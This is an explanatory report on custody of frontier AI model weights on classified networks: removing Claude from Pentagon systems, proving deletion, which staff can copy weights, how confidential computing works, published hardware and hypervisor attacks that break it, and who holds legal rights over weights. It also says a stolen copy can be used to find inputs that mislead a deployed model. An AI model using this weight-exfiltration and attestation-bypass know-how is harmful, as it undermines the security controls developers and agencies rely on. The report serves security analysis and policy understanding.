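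Google Cloud says its air-gapped system includes a backup service and lets agencies run the same work across several data centres. Features like these keep a service running when equipment fails, but they also add places an administrator has to check when deleting a model.

### Replacement instead of repair

The California court found that deployed Claude models are static and do not degrade or change on their own. Anthropic cannot update them like conventional software, and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Users may still get different answers from the same weights if an integrator rewrites the standing instructions or connects a new database.

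Retraining a model usually changes a large share of its weights by small amounts, so a correction can be about as large as the model itself. An inspector can read the few lines of code that a conventional software patch changes, but nobody can tell what a change to the weights does by reading the numbers. A developer that finds a flaw in a deployed model therefore has to send a new file through the whole process again, and the flaw remains until the new version is in service.

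When operators replace a model, they also add the new copy before removing the old one, which they normally keep for a while in case the new one fails. An agency may want to keep the old version much longer, for example to reconstruct why the model gave a particular answer during an operation six months earlier.

Because each version has to pass through all these steps, models on classified networks trail the public ones, but the delay has shrunk considerably. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 14 months before Microsoft's isolated system went live. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached Amazon's Top Secret cloud almost seven months after its public release in June 2024. GPT-5.2 was in both Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds five weeks after its release in December 2025.

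After the weights reach the cloud, the integrator still has work to do. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

A long delay makes the weights less attractive to a rival developer, which may have an equally good model by the time it obtains them. A delay of five weeks makes little difference. The newer version is also closed, so the thief could not download it instead.

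A foreign intelligence service has other reasons to want the file and cares less about the model's age. Its staff could run the model with no developer watching. They could also use the stolen copy to search for inputs that mislead the copy the American government uses. Because the government's weights stay the same until the custodian installs a new version, an input that works on the stolen copy will probably keep working until then, unless something else in the system blocks it. An old model is therefore worth stealing for as long as the government relies on it. Claude Gov is a special case because the public never gets the same version, so its age is a poor guide to its value.

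### The order to remove Claude

The best-documented removal of a frontier model from government networks is Claude's. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was banning Anthropic from defense work, after the company refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. He allowed six months for the changeover. In early March Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, issued a memo giving its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems and networks. CBS News reported that these included systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare.

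Officials were to clear the most critical systems first and could grant exemptions. Contractors had to certify full compliance by the deadline, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

Davies issued an almost identical memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory wrote to contractors, asking them to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Contractors reported their own use through a web form. Since software companies build on one another's products, some contractors might not know that an application they used relied on Claude.

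Vincent reported that on 10 September Emil Michael expected the last of the classified work to move off Claude by the end of the month. The department had stopped using Claude by early October. It missed its original target of late August because Claude was built into several systems, according to a Korean summary of a BBC report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). A week later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

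These officials and executives were all talking about the use of Claude. An application stops using Claude when it starts sending its questions to another model, but Claude's weights can stay on the server. According to published descriptions of her memos, Davies ordered the removal of products, services and software. Those descriptions contain nothing about weights, backups or fine-tuned versions.

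After President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's technology, several other agencies complied by closing off access. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, leaders at Homeland Security asked for firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to make sure nobody could see or reach it, according to documents cited by the California court. An agency that reaches a model over the internet can do little more than block access, since the weights are on somebody else's machines, but a classified custodian that only blocked access would still have the weights.

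Amazon's administrators were probably the ones who could delete the files, along with Palantir's if it had its own copies. It is not publicly known whether either company did so. They had some reason to wait, because Breaking Defense had pointed out in July that a defeat for the government could force agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. A custodian that took this risk seriously would have kept at least a backup. The California court ruled against the ban in August, and then an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

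Anthropic could not check from outside whether the weights had been deleted, because it has no access to deployed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help take Claude off the department's systems. The company also had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, so its cleared employees could in principle have watched the deletion. No such visit or independent audit has become public. The public evidence that Claude is gone consists of statements by the officials who ordered the change and a contractor that carried out part of it. These statements are good evidence that the military stopped using Claude, but they only weakly support the claim that nobody kept the weights.

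### Proving that a file is gone

Even a cooperative custodian would have trouble proving that it no longer has the weights. A custodian can easily prove that it has a file by calculating a hash of the file together with a fresh random number from the developer, because it could not produce the right answer without access to the file. No similar test can prove that the file is gone, because a custodian that secretly kept it can withhold the answer.

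An inspector can come closer to confirming that the weights are gone from a single device. If they know its total storage capacity, they can fill all of it with random data and check that the device returns every bit, which would leave no room for the weights. In practice, flash drives set aside spare capacity that users cannot normally reach, and old data can survive there. The test also covers only the devices the inspector knows about, so it would miss a delivery drive in somebody's safe.

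Ordinary deletion is even weaker. It usually removes only the entry that tells the computer where the file is, and the data stay until something overwrites them. Shredding a drive destroys the data on it. Classified facilities routinely destroy old drives to protect their own secrets, which also protects the developer's weights. Machines also wear out or become obsolete. A supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts three to five years, according to Vox, but backups may last longer. Keating saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes there, full of nuclear data, though it is not known whether the laboratory also backs up model weights on tape.

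If every stored copy of the weights is encrypted with the same key, the custodian can destroy the key instead of erasing each copy. This makes all the copies unreadable, including forgotten backups. But the custodian then has to prove that nobody copied the key, which is far smaller than the weights and easier to hide. Destroying the key also doesn't help if somebody saved the weights in decrypted form.

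Fine-tuned versions are harder to find. An administrator can search a network for files whose hash matches the original, but further training changes the hash, as does storing the same weights at lower precision. Comparing the numbers directly would usually show that one model was derived from the other, but the inspector would need to read the suspect file. If an agency trained it on secret reports, it may refuse to show the file to the developer. Some fine-tuning produces only a small add-on that is useless without the original weights, so deleting the original is enough. After full retraining, the agency has a complete model that works without the original.

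Before the first delivery, a developer can ask for an inventory of every drive, server and backup that will store the weights, and for the right to send a cleared employee to watch the destruction. It can also give each custodian a version of the weights with small, distinct changes that do not affect the answers. If a copy turns up elsewhere, those changes may show which installation it came from, unless further training has obscured them. A custodian could still keep a copy, but passing it on would be riskier.

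## Who is technically able to read or copy the weights

Keeping a usable copy of a model requires either the unencrypted weights or the encrypted file and its key. A custodian could therefore have kept Claude after the military stopped using it only if some of its staff could get one or the other.

Any server that runs a frontier model today has the unencrypted weights somewhere in it. Methods exist for calculating with encrypted numbers, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that they are not yet practical for models of this size.

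### From the disk to the graphics chip

Operators normally encrypt the weights on disk with a key of about 32 bytes, then encrypt that key with a master key that stays in a key management service. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted key to the service, which checks the server's permission, decrypts the key and returns it.

Disk encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive, but not from the organisation that runs the key service, because that organisation decides who can use the keys. Many sites keep the master key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. But an administrator who cannot extract the key may still be able to make the module use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key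 service's policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the file.

The decryption key is 64 characters long when written out and fits on a slip of paper. Anyone who has a leftover copy of the encrypted file, for example on a delivery drive, needs only the key from inside the classified network to read the weights. Using a separate key for each site at least prevents one leaked key from exposing every installation.

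Backups of the encrypted file are harmless as long as the key is stored elsewhere. A saved image of a running server is more dangerous because it can include the contents of memory or a decrypted file that the server stored to restart faster. Google Cloud lists virtual machine snapshots among the secret-level services for its air-gapped system, so an administrator has an ordinary tool for making such images.

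The administrator of the physical server (the host) can read the weights without a backup, because on an ordinary machine this person can read the memory of any running program. *Security Model*, by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, states that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory. Cloud servers usually also run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. An ordinary hypervisor can read or copy a virtual machine's memory from outside, and the software inside may never detect it.

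The weights can also be read as they travel from the processor's main memory to the graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the calculation. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on model theft from working servers, found that these transfers are unencrypted and follow a regular pattern. Common AI software also keeps the weights in large continuous blocks of GPU memory and reads them in a predictable order, which makes them easy to find. The paper considers attacks in which a malicious GPU reads its neighbours' memory over their shared high-speed network, or a person attaches a listening device to the link between processor and GPU. Protecting only the processor is therefore not enough, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* also points out.

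An analyst who only queries the model has less access than any of these people, because the model's answers do not contain the weights.

### How confidential computing shuts the administrator out

Confidential computing tries to make the plain weights available to one approved program and nobody else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describe much the same sequence:

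1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site. It also writes a policy that lists which software may receive the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that stays inside the chip. The hardware calculates a hash of the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor puts the measurement and the public key into a report and signs it with a key that depends on a secret in the chip. The GPU signs a report of its own.
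4. A verifier checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. It also checks that no manufacturer has revoked a certificate, which would mean that the hardware is no longer trustworthy.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report. Only the virtual machine has the private key, so administrators who pass the message along cannot open it.
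6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU decrypts them in its own memory, which the host cannot read.

An administrator can still copy the file, but only in encrypted form. If they change the software to save an unencrypted copy, the software's measurement changes and the key service does not release the key. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that an administrator can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start it.

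Nvidia's claim that a developer using this design "retains exclusive control" of its weights on a customer's premises is true only if the developer can trust whoever writes the approved software and whoever sets the key policy. A cloud company that builds the software could add a function that sends out the weights, and a developer that builds it could add one that leaks the agency's data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that every party be able to read the source code. Each can then compile it and check that the result matches the installed program exactly.

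Approved software can also contain an unintended flaw that lets an attacker extract the weights, and its measurement will still match. The administrator of the key policy can more simply add the measurement of their own program to the approved list and then receive the key through the normal process. Nvidia lists both vulnerable software and a compromised key administrator among the dangers its design does not cover.

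Confidential computing also keeps out people with good reasons to examine the model's internals. If an agency wants to fine-tune a model or have its specialists examine the weights, the developer has to approve a program for that purpose too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings out of their design.

The links between the GPUs that share a model also need protection, but the 2025 design paper does not cover them. Nvidia has since extended its protection across a whole rack of chips in its Vera Rubin system, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*. The processor, the GPUs and their connections all have to support the protection, and somebody has to turn it on, so buying a recent GPU is not enough.

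### Checking a machine that cannot call out

The commercial version of this process usually relies on internet connections, which an air gap blocks. The verifier can send a GPU's report to an Nvidia service and a processor's report to Intel Trust Authority. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a tested installation in which the virtual machine connects to the security company Fortanix both to prove its condition and to get its key.

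The site therefore needs its own verifier and key service. Fortanix sells versions that run on the customer's premises. Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, a local system that stores the approved measurements and information about revoked certificates. *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for air-gapped networks. The customer runs it under an agreement with Nvidia.

A local verifier works well when an agency wants to protect its data from a cloud company. It works less well for a developer that wants to protect its weights from the agency, because an agency that runs both the machines and the verifier is checking itself. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping control of the key service and having it check the manufacturers' signatures directly, without relying on the agency's verifier.

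Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to run a key service, and an air gap changes the risks of each. The easiest is the cloud company's own service, using the developer's account. Behind an air gap, the custodian's staff would administer that service, so the developer would have to trust them not to change the policy.

The developer could instead run the key service on its own machine. That machine would have to be inside the classified network, so the developer would need either to have accredited space and cleared staff there or to leave a locked device in the custodian's building.

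The key service can also run inside the protected memory, so that the key is created there and never leaves. A RAND report on securing model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, defines five security levels. The top two, for models that need protection from state-backed attackers, effectively require this arrangement. However, some confidential virtual machines have no safe place to store a key permanently. If the key exists only in memory, a power failure erases it, and at an air-gapped site the developer may then have to deliver the weights again.

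A developer with a connection to the servers can refuse the key every time one starts. Without a connection, it can refuse only if it controls the local key service or has written the refusal into the policy in advance, for example as an expiry date. An expiry date works only if the custodian cannot turn back the clock. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models switched off until somebody needs to load the weights. At a classified site, a cleared employee of the developer could turn it on. But servers restart at all hours, and a military user will not want to wait for a contractor in the middle of an operation. Refusing the key also has no effect on a server that has already loaded the model.

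News about compromised hardware also reaches these sites late. An online verifier can check within seconds whether a certificate is still valid, but an offline verifier relies on the last revocation list that somebody carried in. If the site updates its list once a month, a chip whose maker has revoked its certificate may keep receiving keys for up to a month. The site could set its verifier to reject any list more than a few days old, but one late delivery would then stop the model from restarting.

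*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows why these updates matter. Using software alone, the researchers extracted a root secret from an AMD server processor that many data centres use. The processor derives its signing keys from that secret, so someone who has it can presumably sign a false report that the machine has the latest security updates, and the signature will look genuine. A verifier cannot detect this from the report and has to learn from another source that it should no longer trust the chip.

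Attestation also doesn't prove where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on diverted connections, in which a client checks a genuine server but ends up encrypting its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. A classified site has an advantage over a public cloud here because its set of machines is fixed, so the key service can keep a list of their individual processors and refuse all others.

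### What developers and chip makers say they use

Google's Gemini is the closed model with the most public evidence of confidential computing on customers' premises. Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, announced that Google would offer Gemini there on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the announcement, an Nvidia executive credits confidential computing with improving the system's privacy and security. In a Chinese-language launch text, Google specifies that the platform supports Intel's confidential computing on CPUs and Nvidia's on GPUs, to guard sensitive data against tampering and leaks.

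In April 2026 Nvidia wrote that unauthorized parties, "including the infrastructure operators", could not see or alter the protected data. If this protection also covers Gemini's weights, it would matter most where Google does not run the machines. Google (2025) confirms that a third party or the customer can be the most powerful administrator of its air-gapped cloud. Google lets customers manage the keys to their own data, but it is not publicly clear who holds the key to Gemini's weights.

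A platform can support confidential computing without every installation using it. Google Cloud's list of secret-level services, last reviewed in April 2026, includes Gemini, GPU servers, key management and hardware security modules, but not confidential virtual machines or attestation. This is only weak evidence that they are missing, since Google could have built both into the Gemini service. However, no public source confirms that a classified copy of Gemini uses confidential computing.

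Evidence from allied governments has the same gap. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, part of its defence ministry, and two other Singaporean agencies were among the early users of Gemini on Google's on-premises system, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. It is not public whether each agency chose the connected or the air-gapped version, or whether the weights run in protected memory.

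Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs presents design principles and does not describe how any copy of Claude runs in a classified region. It mentions Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed so that its own operators have no access to customers' virtual machines, and another company has checked that design. If Amazon's classified regions use Nitro in the same way, Claude's weights there would have considerable protection from individual Amazon employees. Anthropic would still be relying on Amazon as a company, because Amazon built and controls the system.

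Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service runs models in a confidential virtual machine and uses Intel Trust Authority as its verifier. Cohere says it is designed to hide customers' prompts and the model's responses from everyone who operates the service, including Cohere. The same technique can protect weights, but this version depends on an outside verifier that an air-gapped site could not reach.

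It is not documented whether Microsoft's classified copies of OpenAI's models, Oracle's copies of Grok or the model servers behind Palantir's Maven use confidential computing. Microsoft has the technology, since it sells confidential virtual machines in its commercial cloud. There is some reason to doubt that Los Alamos uses it on Venado, whose Grace Hopper chips include Nvidia's own processor. Nvidia's reference design for confidential computing calls for an AMD or Intel processor and does not list Grace Hopper as a supported platform.

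### A custodian with the hardware in hand

A server keeps its main memory on removable modules beside the processor. Confidential computing encrypts the data on these modules, but chip makers weakened the encryption so that it could cover far more memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attribute the change to the move from 512 megabytes of protected memory on personal computers to a terabyte on servers. On the newer systems, encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repetitions. The processor also cannot detect whether the data it reads is the latest version.

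In 2025 researchers exploited this with cheap devices that fit between the processor and a memory module. One attack, Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory and used a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the team work. For another attack, TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 and used second-hand equipment to target the newer type, DDR5, on Intel and AMD servers. They extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates and passed every check.

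With that key, they could sign false reports about any software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer while running GPU work without any protection. A custodian who did the same could send the developer's key service a false report, receive the 32-byte decryption key, and decrypt the whole weights file on an ordinary server. It would not need to read a terabyte of weights out of protected memory.

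In September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published a more practical attack. It uses a device whose parts cost $159 and which an attacker can install in minutes during a single visit, according to De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*. The attacker also has to control the server's software, as a custodian does, and can carry out the rest of the attack through software. The device makes a processor keep using old data as if it were current. On Intel's system, this let the researchers replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of an approved one. Earlier DDR5 devices could only observe memory and had to slow it down, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

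Intel and AMD do not dispute these results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave a similar answer to an earlier attack. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from what its design protects against. A software update could not repair the basic weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026) finds that a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not make those changes through an update.

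The manufacturers' position makes sense for an ordinary cloud customer, because the cloud company guards its buildings and an outsider can't easily reach a server. *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about well-guarded data centres. A classified facility is guarded better still. A rogue technician there would have to bring an unapproved device past security, open the right server and get help from somebody who controls its software.

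But the custodian controls these guards, so a developer that wants to keep the custodian out must rely on the custodian to restrain itself. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery and legally compelled access as ways to reach the hardware. A government agency could order any of these, and at a site it runs it could send its own staff. The RAND conditions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite require protection against physical attacks at the two highest security levels, and on this evidence current Intel and AMD servers do not meet that requirement.

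A list of approved processors stops a custodian from using a secret machine in another building, because the key service doesn't recognise that machine's processor. It does not stop the custodian from attacking the approved machine they already have. Developers can also ask for tamper-evident seals and inspections by their own cleared staff, which make an attack harder to hide.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their reports. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets privileged software recover data from inside them. Manufacturers can sometimes fix such flaws with updates, but an air-gapped site stays exposed until someone carries the update in and gets it approved. Until then, a single host administrator may be able to read or change data that confidential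 computing is supposed to protect.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers, and none involved stealing a frontier model. Even so, they show that confidential computing gives a developer little assurance against an organisation that controls the building, software and hardware and has decided to copy the weights. On a system with current updates, it is still a strong obstacle to a single dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the host remotely.

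### Abilities by actor

The table compares an ordinary server with one that uses confidential computing. The right-hand column applies when the developer controls the key policy, the system is up to date and the approved software has no serious flaws. "Running the model" means operating it independently, not just asking it questions through an approved application.

| Actor | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
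|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Cannot run, copy, alter or examine the weights; can only question the model | Same |
| Integrator without server access | Cannot run, copy, alter or examine the weights; can change the instructions around the model | Same |
| Storage or backup staff without keys | Can copy the encrypted file; cannot run, alter or examine the model | Same |
| Host or hypervisor administrator | Can run, copy, alter and examine | Can start or stop the approved program and copy the encrypted file; cannot alter or examine the weights |
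| Key-policy administrator | Can run, copy, alter and examine, if they can also reach the file | Same, by approving their own program; this role now belongs to the developer |
| Technician with the hardware but no passwords or keys | Can take encrypted drives; can copy and examine weights by tapping unencrypted links, with skill and equipment | Can take encrypted drives; needs control of the software as well for the known attacks |
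| Custodian organisation, using its administrators and technicians together | Can run, copy, alter and examine | Could do all four after a successful physical attack |
| Agency that does not run the machines | Cannot run, copy, alter or examine without the custodian's help | Same, and also needs the developer's approval or a successful attack |
| Developer without access to the site | Cannot reach the installed copy, but still has the original | Same, but can set the key policy in advance |

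## Who has the legal right to keep, change and examine the weights

An administrator may be able to copy a model's weights without having the right to, and the company that owns the weights may have no right to enter the building where they are stored. Possession means having the weights on machines one controls. Ownership means holding the intellectual property in them, mainly as a trade secret. A licence is the owner's permission to use the weights in certain ways, such as running them on one network. Inspection means studying the weights or the model's internal activity as it runs, and permission to use a model doesn't necessarily include it. When an agency uses Claude in Amazon's top-secret cloud, Amazon possesses the weights, Anthropic owns them, and the agency has permission to query the model, but none of the three has an obvious right to study that copy.

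### What a commercial licence covers

The US government normally buys commercial software on the licence the vendor offers other customers, unless the terms conflict with federal law or the agency's needs. Different rules apply to software developed for the government. *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the standard categories as unlimited, government purpose and restricted rights. Which category applies depends largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for everything, it can usually do what it likes with the software. If the government and the company shared the cost, the government can use the software for government work and pass it to other contractors for that purpose, including the developer's competitors. If the company paid, the government can run a limited number of copies, keep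 a backup and make changes for its own use.

Developers fund frontier models privately, so they can offer them as commercial products on their own terms. Claude Gov's status is less clear because Anthropic makes it only for national security customers. A product can remain commercial after minor modifications for the government, but the Pentagon would have a stronger claim to wider rights if it had paid for those modifications.

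OpenAI's standard services agreement bars customers from reverse engineering the service, extracting data from it in unapproved ways or, with some exceptions, using its output to develop competing models. The OpenAI terms that the reseller Carahsoft publishes for government buyers contain the same restrictions. These terms suit a customer who reaches the model over the internet, but a custodian that holds the weights on its own servers also needs terms on how many copies it may make, who may retrain the model and what happens to the backups. No large developer is known to have published such terms for a classified deployment.

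The ban on reverse engineering matters because federal trade secret law does not treat taking apart a lawfully acquired product as theft, so an agency that lawfully held the weights could otherwise probably study them as it wished. Depending on the licence's wording, even searching the weights for hidden behavior might breach it. Copyright is a less certain protection because it is unsettled whether numbers produced by automated training qualify.

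When a commercial licence ends, the customer usually has to stop using the software and return or delete every copy. Drives normally cannot leave a secret network, so the developer has to accept a certificate that the customer has deleted the copies.

If an agency keeps a copy anyway, the developer can generally sue only for money. A copyright owner cannot get an injunction against the federal government for infringement and has to claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. Contract claims usually go to the same court or to an appeals board, and neither normally orders an agency to return anything. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without authority commits a crime, but that prohibition doesn't cover an agency that keeps a file without disclosing it.

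The developer may not have a contract with the agency. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the military used Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and it was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A subcontractor generally cannot sue the government for breach of a contract it did not sign, so Anthropic would have had to pursue its partner or persuade the partner to bring the claim.

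Ordinary defense contracts also limit what a company can do during a dispute. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working until the dispute is settled. A developer under such a contract could not withdraw its support even if it believed the agency had made an unauthorized copy of the weights.

### Prototype agreements and the right to retrain

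The Pentagon's direct 2025 agreements with the AI companies are "other transactions", a form of agreement that Congress created outside the normal procurement regulations. The parties can negotiate almost everything, including who owns retrained weights and whether the developer must keep working during a dispute. A successful prototype can lead to a production agreement without a new competition, so terms negotiated for the prototype may last for years.

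This freedom helps whichever side has more leverage. A developer can refuse rights that the government would get under a standard contract, and the department can ask for more rights than a commercial licence gives. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman calls the result "regulation by contract". She is concerned with surveillance and weapons, but the phrase also applies to the weights, because no statute specifically determines who may retrain a model delivered to the military.

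The department's interest in retraining comes partly from its experience with aircraft. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the armed services lacked the technical data rights they needed to maintain several weapon systems. The Air Force wanted to service its C-17 transport planes at government depots, but some suppliers refused to provide the data. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025) replaced guidance from 2001 under which officials sought only the rights they absolutely needed.

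An AI supplement followed in August 2025. It tells officials to plan how they will secure rights to model weights if a program will retrain models or move them between platforms. Possible negotiating aims include letting outside partners modify a system and transferring it to coalition partners. An allied government could therefore receive a copy if the developer had agreed to this in the original contract, but the supplement is not evidence that any ally has one.

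Trope counts nine references to retraining in the supplement's 15 pages and argues that the department left out the main issue, which is who controls the retraining. A developer might be willing to retrain a model itself but not to let the agency or a competitor do so. It might also object to the purpose. Trope's example is a model supplied for aerial reconnaissance that the department later retrains to select targets. The department may be unable to discuss such plans with a company without clearance. Trope expects some developers not to bid if the department favours bidders who let it retrain models as it likes.

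The department's insistence on "any lawful use" also leaves this unsettled, because the phrase concerns the purposes for which officials may use a model. A licence could allow every lawful purpose and still limit the agency to one copy that it may not alter. But if the contract has no separate clause on retraining, the department could argue that retraining is itself a lawful use.

Licences can also depend on who is using the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Pentagon contract does not cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA unless it is modified. An NSA analyst might therefore be able to reach a server that holds OpenAI's weights but have no right under that contract to use them.

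The Energy Department, which oversees Los Alamos, also leaves much to negotiation. Its *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, written for the Genesis Mission on AI in science, puts the division of intellectual property in a separate agreement for each project. OpenAI's terms for the models on Venado are not public.

### The contracts released in September 2026

The news site The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes four agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting. The article dates them to July 2025, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced them together on 14 July in *CDAO Announces Partnerships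 with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). But HigherGov, a database of government contracts, dates OpenAI's award to June and lists a potential value of just under $2 million and an end date of June 2027.

Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the lawsuit was necessary partly because other transactions are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending website.

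The Intercept's two articles on the documents report no terms on who owns the weights, what data rights the government has, or what happens to the weights when an agreement ends. All four agreements include a passage on "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, which is the closest reported language to fine-tuning. The phrase could mean that the companies train special versions for the department, or that they improve their next general models after hearing what the military needs. The agreements allow the companies to receive test datasets and briefings on military operations, which would be useful for either purpose.

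The redacted passages may contain terms on the weights. The government blacked out its descriptions of items added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The terms may also be in licences between the developers and the cloud companies, which a request to the Pentagon would not normally produce.

The only contract in the set that covers a deployment on classified networks is OpenAI's, dated 27 February 2026. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work with military units, including combatant commands. Its "System Oversight" section is entirely blacked out. The Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the comparison reveals little.

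The parties dispute the status of an earlier OpenAI document, labelled P00003. It lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that wrote that the document was not final. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed agreement did not contain it.

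A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if the two sides had signed a contract containing the phrase and later replaced it, but OpenAI's denial would then be false. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none that it received was marked as a draft. Until the government releases the correct version, the evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted the clause but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

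The disputed clause tells us less about who owns the weights than the heading above it, which covers the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of mission models. The 27 February contract has the same heading, with the text underneath blacked out. OpenAI therefore probably agreed to refine models specifically for the military, which would mean a separate set of weights. The name suggests that OpenAI owns them, but this is weak evidence without the licence terms.

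### Weights trained on secret data

Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. A developer's original weights normally don't meet any of these conditions, so installing them on a top-secret server does not by itself make them classified. The drive that carried them in may have to stay on the network, but the copies on the developer's own machines remain unclassified.

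Fine-tuning on secret reports changes this. The government has then produced the new weights, or had them produced, and they may reveal the reports. Language models memorise some of their training text, and researchers have repeatedly got them to reproduce it word for word. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a set of weights contains no secrets, so a cautious official would classify the file at the level of the most sensitive data used in training.

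Training a model on restricted reports also makes access harder to manage. A database can hide a report from an analyst who isn't allowed to read it, but a model trained on that report might repeat part of it to any user. The safest rule is to give the model only to people cleared for all of its training data. Keeping the weights unchanged, as Microsoft did with its isolated system in 2024, avoids this problem.

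If the fine-tuned weights are classified, the developer cannot copy them back to its own unclassified systems. Its employees need both a clearance and an official need to know before they can examine the weights, and a company clearance like Anthropic's does not establish a need to know. What they learn may also be classified. For example, if a cleared engineer finds that training on reports about a foreign missile has weakened the model's refusals, the engineer may be unable to describe the problem to the colleagues who could fix it in the next version.

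Nuclear weapons data are subject to stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about weapon design no matter who produced it, so a model trained on such data at Los Alamos could also fall under the Act.

Classification also gives the developer some protection against theft. Removing the original weights from the network without permission may only breach a contract, whereas deliberately removing classified weights is a crime. Copying them to an unapproved system is a spill that security officers have to investigate. But the developer loses its own access to the classified weights.

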